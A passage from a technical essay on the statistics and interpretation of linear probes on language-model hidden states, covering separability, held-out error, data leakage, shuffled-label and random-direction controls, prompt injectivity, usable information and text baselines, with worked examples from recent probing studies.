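Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N ≤ d + 1, there are at most d tosses, so the probability is 1. With N = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, so the result has either at most d heads or at most d tails, but not both. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability is one half.

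In a model whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, every labelling of up to 2,049 points in general position is separable, as are half of all labellings of 4,098 points. The separable share drops abruptly around that halfway point, from 99.9% at 3,900 points to 0.1% at 4,300. After a reduction to 64 dimensions, every labelling of up to 65 points is separable, as are half of those of 130 points, but fewer than one in a million of those of 200 points. Perfect separation of 200 independent training examples in 64 dimensions would therefore be real evidence that the labels are not arbitrary.

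Hidden states are not always in general position. Before the first attention step, for example, all prompts that end in the same token have identical last-token states, and no boundary can separate identical points. But separable training sets are common. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports fitting linear SVMs to six datasets at each of 28 layers. The SVMs reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations, including all 28 layers for a sarcasm dataset.

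### Held-out accuracy and its error

By the same counting, the training data alone do not determine the probe's prediction for a new point. With 2,048 training points in 2,048 dimensions, any new point brings the total to 2,049, so hyperplanes that fit all the training labels can put the new point in either class. Cover calls such a point ambiguous. The prediction then depends on how the training method chooses among these hyperplanes, such as by preferring a wide margin.

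If two classes really differ, a penalised probe can often find the difference even when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are training examples and countless useless hyperplanes would also fit the data. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) used 852 hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B, each with 3,584 coordinates, to train and test a probe for whether a passage contradicts what the model has learned. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.88 at one layer. 37steps' pattern recognition post *curse of dimensionality* is therefore too strict in concluding that one should avoid spaces with more dimensions than training examples because a classifier there has no reason to generalise.

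Held-out accuracy distinguishes the two cases because arbitrary labels have no pattern to carry over to new examples. With balanced classes, a probe trained on them should score about 50%. On n independent test examples, an accuracy of p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When a probe performs at chance on 300 examples, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.25/300), or 2.9 percentage points. About 95% of such probes would score between 44% and 56%, so a score of 54% is little evidence that the probe has found anything, though 90% can't plausibly be luck. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

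Choosing a layer by its test score adds a bias on top of this error. Suppose none of a model's 16 layers encodes the label and their errors are independent. The best of 16 normally distributed scores averages 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so on 300 examples the best layer would score about 55.1%. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 56%.

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so 16 layers usually amount to fewer than 16 independent tries. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimates between 4.0 and 44.5 effectively independent layers across 15 models. With 300 test examples, selecting the best of that many layers adds roughly 3 to 6 points on average. Choosing the layer on validation data and then scoring it once on the test set removes this gain.

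### Thousands of passages, two books

The standard error above assumes independent examples. Sarfati and colleagues trained SVMs to separate passages from pairs of novels. A novel can supply thousands of passages, but the passages from each pair are repeated measurements of two books, so they are not independent.

When a probe is trained to distinguish two authors using one novel by each, a random split can put one page of a novel in the training set and the next page in the test set. Both pages are likely to mention the same characters and places, so the probe can score well using those details alone. A high score then supports the claim that the hidden states distinguish these two novels, but it can't support a claim about their authors, because the author and book labels divide the pages in exactly the same way.

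When the data are split by book, the probe trains on some of each author's novels and has to classify passages from others, so it has to rely on something that each author's books share. Accuracy may well fall, but that would not make the first result wrong, because the first experiment tested only whether passages from particular books could be told apart. Even the stricter result covers only two authors, and a claim that a model encodes authorship in general would need tests on many pairs.

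The number of books also limits how strong the evidence can be. A natural test compares the probe's accuracy with the accuracy it would reach if the experimenter assigned whole books to the two classes at random. With one book per author, there is only one way to divide them, so the test is impossible. With three each, there are ten ways, and the p-value cannot be below 0.1 even if the true division gives the highest accuracy. With six each, there are 462, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

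Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of precision. If the test set contains m passages from each book, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two passages from the same book, the effective number of examples is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a dataset has 3,000 passages, 150 from each of 20 books, and the within-book correlation is ρ = 0.1, the effective number of independent passages is 189. The standard error of a probe's accuracy at chance is then 3.6 percentage points, instead of the 0.9 it would be if all 3,000 passages were independent.

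How much a careless split matters depends on the data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a described case breaks a regulation. In their random split, 68% of test cases shared a rule with some training case, yet the AUROC was 0.96 with or without those cases. Leakage usually inflates a probe's accuracy, but it can also hide what the probe has learned, as in Yen's dataset of paired prompts that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A random split often put one prompt in training and its twin in the test set. The probe then tended to give the test prompt its twin's label, which was always wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when both members of each pair stayed on the same side of the split.

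### Shuffled labels

A permutation test measures what a probing procedure would score if the labels were arbitrary. The experimenter shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty, and records the held-out accuracy. After K shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (K + 1)

If examples come in groups, such as passages from one book, the shuffle has to move whole groups. Otherwise it treats the passages as independent and makes the result look more certain than it is.

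K, the number of shuffles, also needs to be large enough for a significant result to be possible. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Yen tested 21 layers and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so 100 shuffles could not have produced a significant result at the 5% level. At least 419 would have been necessary.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) used random labels to check a probe on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The probe read the hidden state of the last text token and predicted whether the model had received the real photograph or a black rectangle. In all nine models, accuracy at the best layer was at least 0.99. For three of the models, Hong and Quan then randomly assigned half of the 1,000 hidden states from real photographs to each class and trained the same kind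 of probe. Accuracy averaged 0.478 to 0.486 across layers, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

The result comes from only one random labelling, so it doesn't show the range that chance can produce. For 1,000 independent examples, the standard error at chance is 1.6 points, so averages slightly below chance are unremarkable. They are so far from 0.99 that more shuffles would hardly change the conclusion.

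The control shows that the hidden states do not separate random partitions of the photographs, in which both halves contain about the same mixture. Hong and Quan take it to show that the hidden states do not separate just any partition, but a probe might separate indoor from outdoor scenes in the same photographs very well.

### Random directions

In another common control, the experimenter keeps the labels but replaces the trained probe's weights with a random vector w, scores every hidden state by its weighted sum, and computes the AUROC. The average AUROC over random directions is 0.5 for any data, so it isn't evidence that the trained direction is special, although researchers often treat it as such.

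The reason is symmetry. Reversing w reverses the ranking of the examples, so

AUROC(−w) = 1 − AUROC(w)

The usual method of drawing random directions makes w and −w equally likely. Each direction that scores 0.9 has an opposite that scores 0.1, so the expected score is exactly 0.5 even if the two classes are far apart. The spread of the scores therefore matters, rather than their mean. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the same symmetry for a different statistic and correctly concludes that the null is "a distribution rather than a point".

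The AUROCs of random directions can spread very widely. Suppose one coordinate varies so much more than all the others together that it determines nearly every weighted sum. If that coordinate separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.9, about half of all random directions will score near 0.9 and the other half near 0.1. This case is plausible because hidden states often have a few directions with very large variance, as Holmström and colleagues found.

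Yen found a spread of this size. Yen asked a model to break biographies containing a wrong year into separate claims, then compared 108 claims in which the model restored the true year with 62 in which it copied the wrong one. At the last layer, the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91, while the probe, trained on a different dataset, scored 0.98. At layer 19 the probe scored 0.91, which is well above 0.5 but within the range of the random directions, 2.5% of which scored 0.92 or more at that layer.

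After correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer's score was significant (p = 0.02). But its corrected p-value rose to 0.15 when Yen drew the random directions according to the covariance of the hidden states under test, which favoured the directions in which those states varied most.

*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three ways of drawing random directions. Fully random directions match the data only in scale. Directions drawn from the eight largest principal components also stay within the subspace that contains most of the variation. The third method takes the difference between the hidden states in each matched pair of examples, flips the sign of each difference at random and averages them. This uses the same data and construction as a difference-of-means probe but breaks the consistent link to the label, though the result may still partly align with the real direction.

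Choosing the best layer makes the problem worse, even when the result is scored on separate test data. Sadhu and colleagues took random directions in a 16-layer model, chose the best of 17 positions (the layers plus the initial embedding) on validation data, and got an average AUROC of 0.71 on test data. This procedure favours layers where the random direction happens to point the right way, and because the classes differ along that direction, the advantage carries over to new examples. For tasks such as truthfulness and sentiment, the same procedure gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 without selection.

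*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines whether a model registers that it is being tested. The researchers built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator, then used it to separate 100 benchmark questions from 100 ordinary chat messages. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in each of six models. As a control, they also tried random directions, which stayed near 0.5 at every layer. They took this as confirmation that the separation is specific to their direction.

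The narrow band they plot around the average supports their case, because it indicates that most random directions scored close to chance. An average near 0.5 does not support it on its own. But they drew only ten directions, too few to show how often one would exceed 0.7, and a fair comparison would also score each random direction at its best layer. Noël found that some published evaluation-awareness scores barely exceed a floor measured this way, or fall below it.

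*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that its probe scored 0.814 on 120 held-out items at the best layer, while ten random directions at that layer scored 0.476 ± 0.102. The probe's score is about three standard deviations above 0.5, which is fairly strong evidence for a single layer but weaker for the best of many. With classes of equal size, sampling noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.05. The larger observed spread suggests that even arbitrary directions in this model carry some information about the class.

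A wide spread, if anything, supports the claim that the hidden states encode a difference between the classes, since the difference must be large enough for arbitrary directions to pick up. In Yen's data, probes trained directly on the claims scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. The spread does weaken the narrower conclusion that a particular direction is special, or that a direction learned from one dataset detects the same property in another. Shuffled labels are the better control for whether there is any difference at all.

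### A real difference under the wrong name

Neither control shows which difference the probe has found. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts that called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). At layer 32, cross-validated accuracy was 100%. None of 5,000 label shuffles reached that accuracy, so p was below 0.0002. The hidden states also formed three cleanly separated clusters.

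Chance could not explain the separation in these results. Further tests showed that it arose because the three kinds of problem came in different formats. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the format and the reasoning, so a probe that detects either will score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Splitting the data by source can also leave this kind of confound in place. If all of one novelist's books use single quotation marks and all of another's use double ones, a probe can classify passages from unseen novels perfectly without detecting anything about either writer's style.

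## What does a probe measure if the hidden state already determines the whole prompt?

A language model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about a label than the prompt does. A theorem from 2025 implies that, in exact arithmetic, the last token's state almost never contains less. This one vector therefore almost always contains all the information in the text about its author, style or purpose, even in a model with random weights. We don't need a probe to show that the information is there, but a probe can measure how easily a simple classifier extracts it. That measurement means little without a comparison, such as the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the words.

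### Why a hidden state cannot add information

The entropy of a label Y measures, in bits, the uncertainty of someone who knows only how common each value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally common values give an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing R, and the mutual information is the difference:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

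Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing is an attempt to estimate this quantity, with the hidden state as R.

Suppose half of a set of passages come from Woolf and half from another novelist. If the text X always determines the author Y, I(Y; X) is 1 bit. If a fifth of the passages could equally well be by either author, I(Y; X) is 0.8 bits, and even a perfect reader would be right only 90% of the time.

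The data processing inequality states that for any function f,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

A hidden state R is a function of the prompt X, so it can't contain more information about a property Y than the prompt does, and I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X). R can lose information only if different prompts produce the same vector. If every prompt has its own vector, X can in principle be recovered from R. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so I(Y; R) = I(Y; X).

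Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every vector is unique in BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions. They argued that two vectors of real numbers have almost no chance of being identical.

### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a causal language model gives any two different prompts different last-token states after the final layer. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective. The theorem applies to models with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components that are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0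 and 1.

The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a circle's outline has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. For example, if the prompts differ before the last token, an attention head at the last position can attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same hidden state, and because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but can't squeeze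 it into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training.

The theorem also holds for untrained networks, so you can't tell a trained model from a random one by checking whether its hidden states contain information about the prompt.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to each layer separately. Either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost all weights separate every pair. The vector at the last position before any attention step is an example of guaranteed collision, because two prompts of the same length that end in the same token share it.

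The theorem does not cover every real model. The proof excludes models that use the ReLU activation function, because ReLU has a corner at zero, though most recent models use smooth alternatives. Someone could also create collisions deliberately by giving two vocabulary items identical vectors. Von Strauss notes that the guarantee that training preserves injectivity does not cover common practices such as clipping gradients and computing in low precision.

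The most important idealisation is exact arithmetic. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, while each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, so some prompts must collide, meaning that they produce the same hidden state. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and collisions between ordinary texts seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 halfway through the model.

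Von Strauss also found no collisions when rounding hidden states to 8 bits per coordinate, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because rounding the weights changes which function the model computes, while rounding the states merges nearby vectors.

### Recovering the prompt in practice

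Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It requires the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the process at the next position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for trying every possible prompt of that length. A gradient-guided search makes it much faster. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token.

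In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) optimise a continuous vector at each position and choose a real token only at the end. Their method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% in a run with twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens. The slower run took about 27 seconds per token. It too used the states at all positions.

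Many probes read only the last token's state. The theorem guarantees that this state identifies the prompt but gives no practical way to recover the prompt from that state. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery to future work.

Apart from rounding, any hidden state after the first attention step determines the whole prompt, so missing information can't explain why a probe fails. This also limits what a successful probe can establish, since the same information would be present in an untrained model.

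### Should one use the best probe or a simple one?

If the aim is to estimate mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues argue, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Let q(y | r) be the probability that a probe assigns to label y after receiving state r. Its average loss, −log₂ q(y | r), is the cross-entropy H_q(Y | R), which can never be lower than the true conditional entropy. It follows that

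I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the highest bound. For the bound to hold, the loss must be averaged over the true distribution of examples. Researchers approximate this average with held-out data, so a probe can't raise the bound by memorising the training set.

Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because, in terms of mutual information, learning to predict the label from the state is the same as finding the information about the label in the state.

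They also accept the consequence that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a label as the original sentence does. They therefore suggest that probing may not be well grounded, and that researchers need a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

As a partial remedy, they compare each representation R with a simplified version c(R). They call the difference the gain:

G = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R))

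If c keeps only a word's identity, the gain measures how much the surrounding sentence contributes. The estimated gain for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, was positive in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all eleven, but BERT provided at most 12% more information than the control. The true gain can't be negative, so an estimate below zero means that the probe on R did worse than the probe on c(R).

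Hewitt and Liang's control gives the probe random labels instead of a simplified representation. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is randomised.

Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, rejects mutual information as a basis for probing. His argument uses three imaginary boxes that receive 3SAT logic problems, which no known algorithm solves in polynomial time. The first box outputs a solution whenever one exists. The second does the same but writes "blep" and "fren" instead of 1 and 0, with a coin toss deciding which word stands for which digit. The third outputs a unique serial number for each problem. Since the serial number identifies the problem, it has full mutual information with the answer, but getting the answer from it still requires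 solving the problem. The second box's output only needs decoding, and anyone could learn the code from a few examples.

The injectivity theorem implies that a last-token state uniquely identifies its prompt. Hewitt asks whether the network has also done some of the computation needed to find the label. In his view, a system has knowledge of whatever it makes easier to predict.

Hewitt's position is stronger for questions about what a model has learned. If I(Y; R) always equals I(Y; X), the best way to estimate it may be to train the best possible text classifier and ignore the hidden states, and the answer would describe the texts and labels rather than the model. However, what counts as easy to extract depends on which probes the experimenter allows, and no choice of probes is neutral. Hewitt accepts this and describes extraction results as lower bounds that better methods may raise. The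 two sides may be closer than they appear, since Belinkov notes that another 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues recommends reporting accuracy for probes of varying complexity and preferring those that are both simple and accurate.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues had already defined a version of mutual information for limited classifiers, which Hewitt adopts. Let V be a set of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The V-entropy is the loss of the best probe in the set,

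H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | R)]

where E denotes the average over examples and "inf" the lowest value that the loss can approach. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where H_V(Y) is the loss of the best probe that ignores R. The set V must include probes that ignore their input, so that receiving R can never do harm. If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information.

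Mutual information and usable information differ for the four points that earlier required a multilayer perceptron. The positive points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the negative points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and all four are equally common. The point determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best logistic probe assigns each point a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero with linear probes.

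If a network layer computes the two hidden units from that example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the positive points stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both negative points land on (0, 0). A linear probe can now separate the classes perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit. But the layer has made the two negative points indistinguishable, which reduces the entropy of the point from 2 bits to 1.5. A layer can therefore lose information overall while making a label easier to extract.

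Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found a similar pattern in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. When they used linear probes to identify spoken words, the estimated information rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The data processing inequality rules out any rise in the true information from one layer to the next. When they trained all the later layers as part of the probe, the estimates were higher throughout, so the linear probes had missed information that was present in a nonlinear form.

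The data processing inequality applies to a layer's states at all positions taken together, so the last token's state can still gain information from other positions through attention. Kim and Lee's language probes jumped from about 20% to over 93% after the first layer because the last token's state had gained information this way. After that layer, the state should already identify the prompt, so later improvements reflect information in a form the probes can use more easily. For example, in the Gemma model, Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probe for the level of a question reached about 90% only at layer 11.

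### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how many training examples a probe needs. A label is in a more accessible form if a probe can learn to predict it from 50 examples than if it needs 5,000, even if the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov proposed a measure that accounts for this. As Belinkov explains, they estimate the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

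One way to compute such a code is to send the labels in batches. The sender transmits the first batch without a probe, at 1 bit per label if there are two equally common classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next batch, and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the probe gave a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

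Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and on one set of hidden states the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on the first 100. Those 100 labels take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take 0.15 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. On another set of states, the probe is no better than guessing until it has 500 examples, and then it also reaches 0.9, for a total of 576 bits. A test at the end of training would find no difference between the two sets.

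### Conditional probing

Researchers usually compare a representation R with a simple baseline B, such as word counts, by training a probe on each and subtracting B's score from R's. Hewitt points out that this can hide what R contributes. In his example, a baseline that gives each word its most common part of speech labels 75% of a sentence correctly, failing on "record" where it is used in the less common way. A hypothetical representation that encodes only these exceptions scores 25%. Subtraction gives −50 points, although the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

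Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together:

Perf([R; B]) − Perf(B)

Here Perf measures performance, and [R; B] concatenates the two vectors. In the example, the result is 100% − 75% = 25 percentage points. If performance is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the conditional V-information I_V(R → Y | B), which is the usable information about Y that R adds to B.

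Hewitt and his co-authors tested this on ELMo, an early language model with two layers. Earlier work had found parts of speech easier to decode from the first layer than from the second. When they conditioned on the input word vectors, the difference shrank by roughly half. Much of the first layer's advantage therefore came from information that the word alone provided.

The same method would suit a study of authorship, with word counts as B and the last token's state as R. A probe on both might do better than a probe on either alone, even if the state by itself were no better than word counts. With little data, though, the combined probe's held-out score can fall below the baseline's even if the state adds information that word counts lack, because the longer input gives the probe more weights to fit.

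### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline tests a different explanation for a probe's accuracy. A classifier on word counts measures how well the vocabulary alone predicts the label. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer, can also use what the model learned about individual words in training, such as that "furious" resembles "angry", but not word order or context. A network with the same architecture but random weights does mix information between positions, but not in ways learned from training. Some studies also compare a probe with an upper bound, which Belinkov calls a skyline, such as human accuracy or the accuracy of a separate model trained to predict the label directly from the text.

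Random networks can be surprisingly strong baselines. If each word has its own random vector, the average of these vectors over a text still records roughly how often each word occurs, and a linear probe can learn which words predict the property. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers in their digit recogniser could lower a probe's error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Without correcting for multiple tests, the study found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The proposed test replaces the shuffled labels of a permutation test with random networks. Researchers train one probe on the real model and one on each of many randomised copies, then calculate the p-value as before, from the number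 of copies whose probes score at least as well as the real model's.

The paper applied this test to three tasks, using 100 random networks. For sentiment, it used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged BERT's hidden states over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those of probes on the random networks. A shuffled-label test could not have revealed this problem, because a random network's states also carry information about the label.

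This result undermines the common practice of comparing a sentiment probe only with chance. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, though. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random networks kept the trained input embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in location from the input embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the model. The paper calls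 this improvement slight, so the large gap partly reflects how little the random networks differed from one another. Most of what the probe found about location was already in the vectors for single tokens.

### An example with emotions

A study of emotion reports several of these baselines for the same task. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to predict which of ten emotions a short description of a situation illustrates. They used 400 descriptions per emotion, averaged the hidden states over each text, and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data. The scores on 800 held-out descriptions were as follows:

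| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average, layer 11 | 52.1% |
| Probe on averaged input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Sparse linear probe, layer 11 | 60.9% |
| Linear probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

The best probe scores 53.6 points above chance. Word counts alone account for 44.6 of those points, and the hidden states add the other 9.0. With 800 test examples, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gap of 9 is unlikely to be luck. The input embeddings do no better than word counts, which suggests that the gain comes from combining words in context rather than from better representations of single words. A comparison with a random-weight network would help check this, but the study did not include one.

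The choice of probe also matters. On the same layer, a classifier that assigns each description to the nearest class average scored lower than word counts did. A researcher who used only this classifier would have concluded that the hidden states offered nothing beyond the words.

But the linear probe needed fewer training examples than word counts did. With 80 descriptions per emotion, a quarter of the training set, it reached 58.7%, which is better than word counts did with all 320. In this sense too, the emotion is easier to learn from the hidden states.

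The labels limit how high any score could go. "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry", but "furious" would have fit equally well. On that pair, the probe scored 60.9% and word counts scored 57.2%, where chance is 50%. On "afraid" and "terrified", word counts did slightly better than the probe. The probe's advantage was largest for emotions that clearly differ, such as "furious" and "grateful", where it scored 98.0% and word counts scored 87.5%. Testing people on the same task would show whether 63.6% is close to the best score anyone could get from these texts.

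### Queries with misleading words

A stricter test uses prompts whose words point to the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for three yes-or-no properties of a request to an AI system: whether the system needs outside information, whether it has to process that information, and whether it has to change something in the world, such as making a booking. The probes read the last token's state before the model answered. A prediction counted as correct only if all three properties were right, so chance is 12.5%.

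Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. They then used a separate set of 220 requests with misleading wording. One of these states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
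|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Hidden-state probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The probe beats the best baseline by 8 points on ordinary requests and by about 22 on requests with misleading wording. The other three models in the study show much the same pattern. This is good evidence that the probes use more than vocabulary. But they also lose about a third of their accuracy when the wording is misleading, so they must depend partly on the same cues as the baselines.

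The drop differs greatly between properties. Llama's probe for whether a request changes something in the world was still right on 97.3% of the requests written to mislead on that point. Its probe for whether information needs processing was right on only 67.1%, while a classifier using word counts was right on 44.3%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, which confirms that the wording misled the word-count classifier.

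The comparison with the sentence-embedding baseline is limited evidence because the embeddings came from E5, a much smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters may represent language better in general, and a stronger text classifier might close some of the gap.

Choo and colleagues also asked the models to classify the ordinary requests in words, after showing them four examples. Llama got all three properties right for 68.0% of the requests, which is worse than the word-count classifier. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had learned the paper's definitions from 1,600 labelled requests. Much of a trained probe's success can likewise come from its training labels, so a text-only baseline should train on the same examples.

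A probe's advantage over a baseline also depends on the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes in four models to detect harmful requests, using a dataset that deliberately puts the same alarming words in both classes. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while "How can I kill a person?" is not. On types of request held out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On requests from another source, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64, so the advantage in one model was only 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Reporting only the first dataset would have greatly overstated what the probes extract beyond the words.

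## What does a nonlinear probe show that a linear one does not?

An MLP probe can often learn labels that depend on a combination of features when a linear probe can't. If the MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, the hidden states contain enough information to predict the property. But the model may not have combined that information itself, because the probe can learn to combine it from the training labels.

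### Two features and one label

Suppose a model's hidden states represent two features of a remark: whether its wording is favourable and whether the event it describes is good. A researcher labels a remark ironic if the two don't match. Let x₁ be +1 for favourable wording and −1 for unfavourable wording, and let x₂ be +1 for a good event and −1 for a bad one. The remarks then form four clusters, which we can take to be equally large:

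| Remark | Wording, x₁ | Event, x₂ | Label | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful, the train is early" | +1 | +1 | sincere | −1 |
| "Wonderful, the train is cancelled" | +1 | −1 | ironic | +1 |
| "Dreadful, the train is early" | −1 | +1 | ironic | +1 |
| "Dreadful, the train is cancelled" | −1 | −1 | sincere | −1 |

As with the corners of a square earlier, opposite clusters belong to the same class. This pattern is an exclusive-or (XOR), meaning the label is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds. Both classes average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and logistic regression again gets 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A line separating one ironic cluster from the other three would be right 75% of the time, but its logistic loss would be higher. The AUROC is 0.5 for every direction because each class's scores are symmetric around zero.

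An MLP with the same two hidden units as before, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), can separate the classes. Their sum minus 1 gives the scores in the last column. If each coordinate varies around its cluster's centre with a standard deviation of 0.2, this probe classifies about 99.97% of points correctly.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran nearly the same test with two artificial features embedded in 64 dimensions. A linear probe scored 50.1%, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of coordinates, scored 100%. In the irony example, the product x₁x₂ would separate ironic from sincere prompts, since it is −1 for both ironic clusters and +1 for both sincere ones.

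### What a gap between the probes can mean

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) subtracts a linear probe's accuracy from an MLP probe's, calls the difference the "probe gap", and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. That conclusion would be wrong in the irony example, where the model stores two features, each along its own direction, and only the probe combines them. The same gap could also appear if the model had computed which remarks were ironic and stored the result in a curved arrangement.

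The gap between the paper's linear and MLP scores could be large even if a trained linear probe would find the property. The MLP is trained, but the linear score comes from applying the model's output weights to an earlier layer without any training, so it could be low for a property that lies along a direction those weights ignore.

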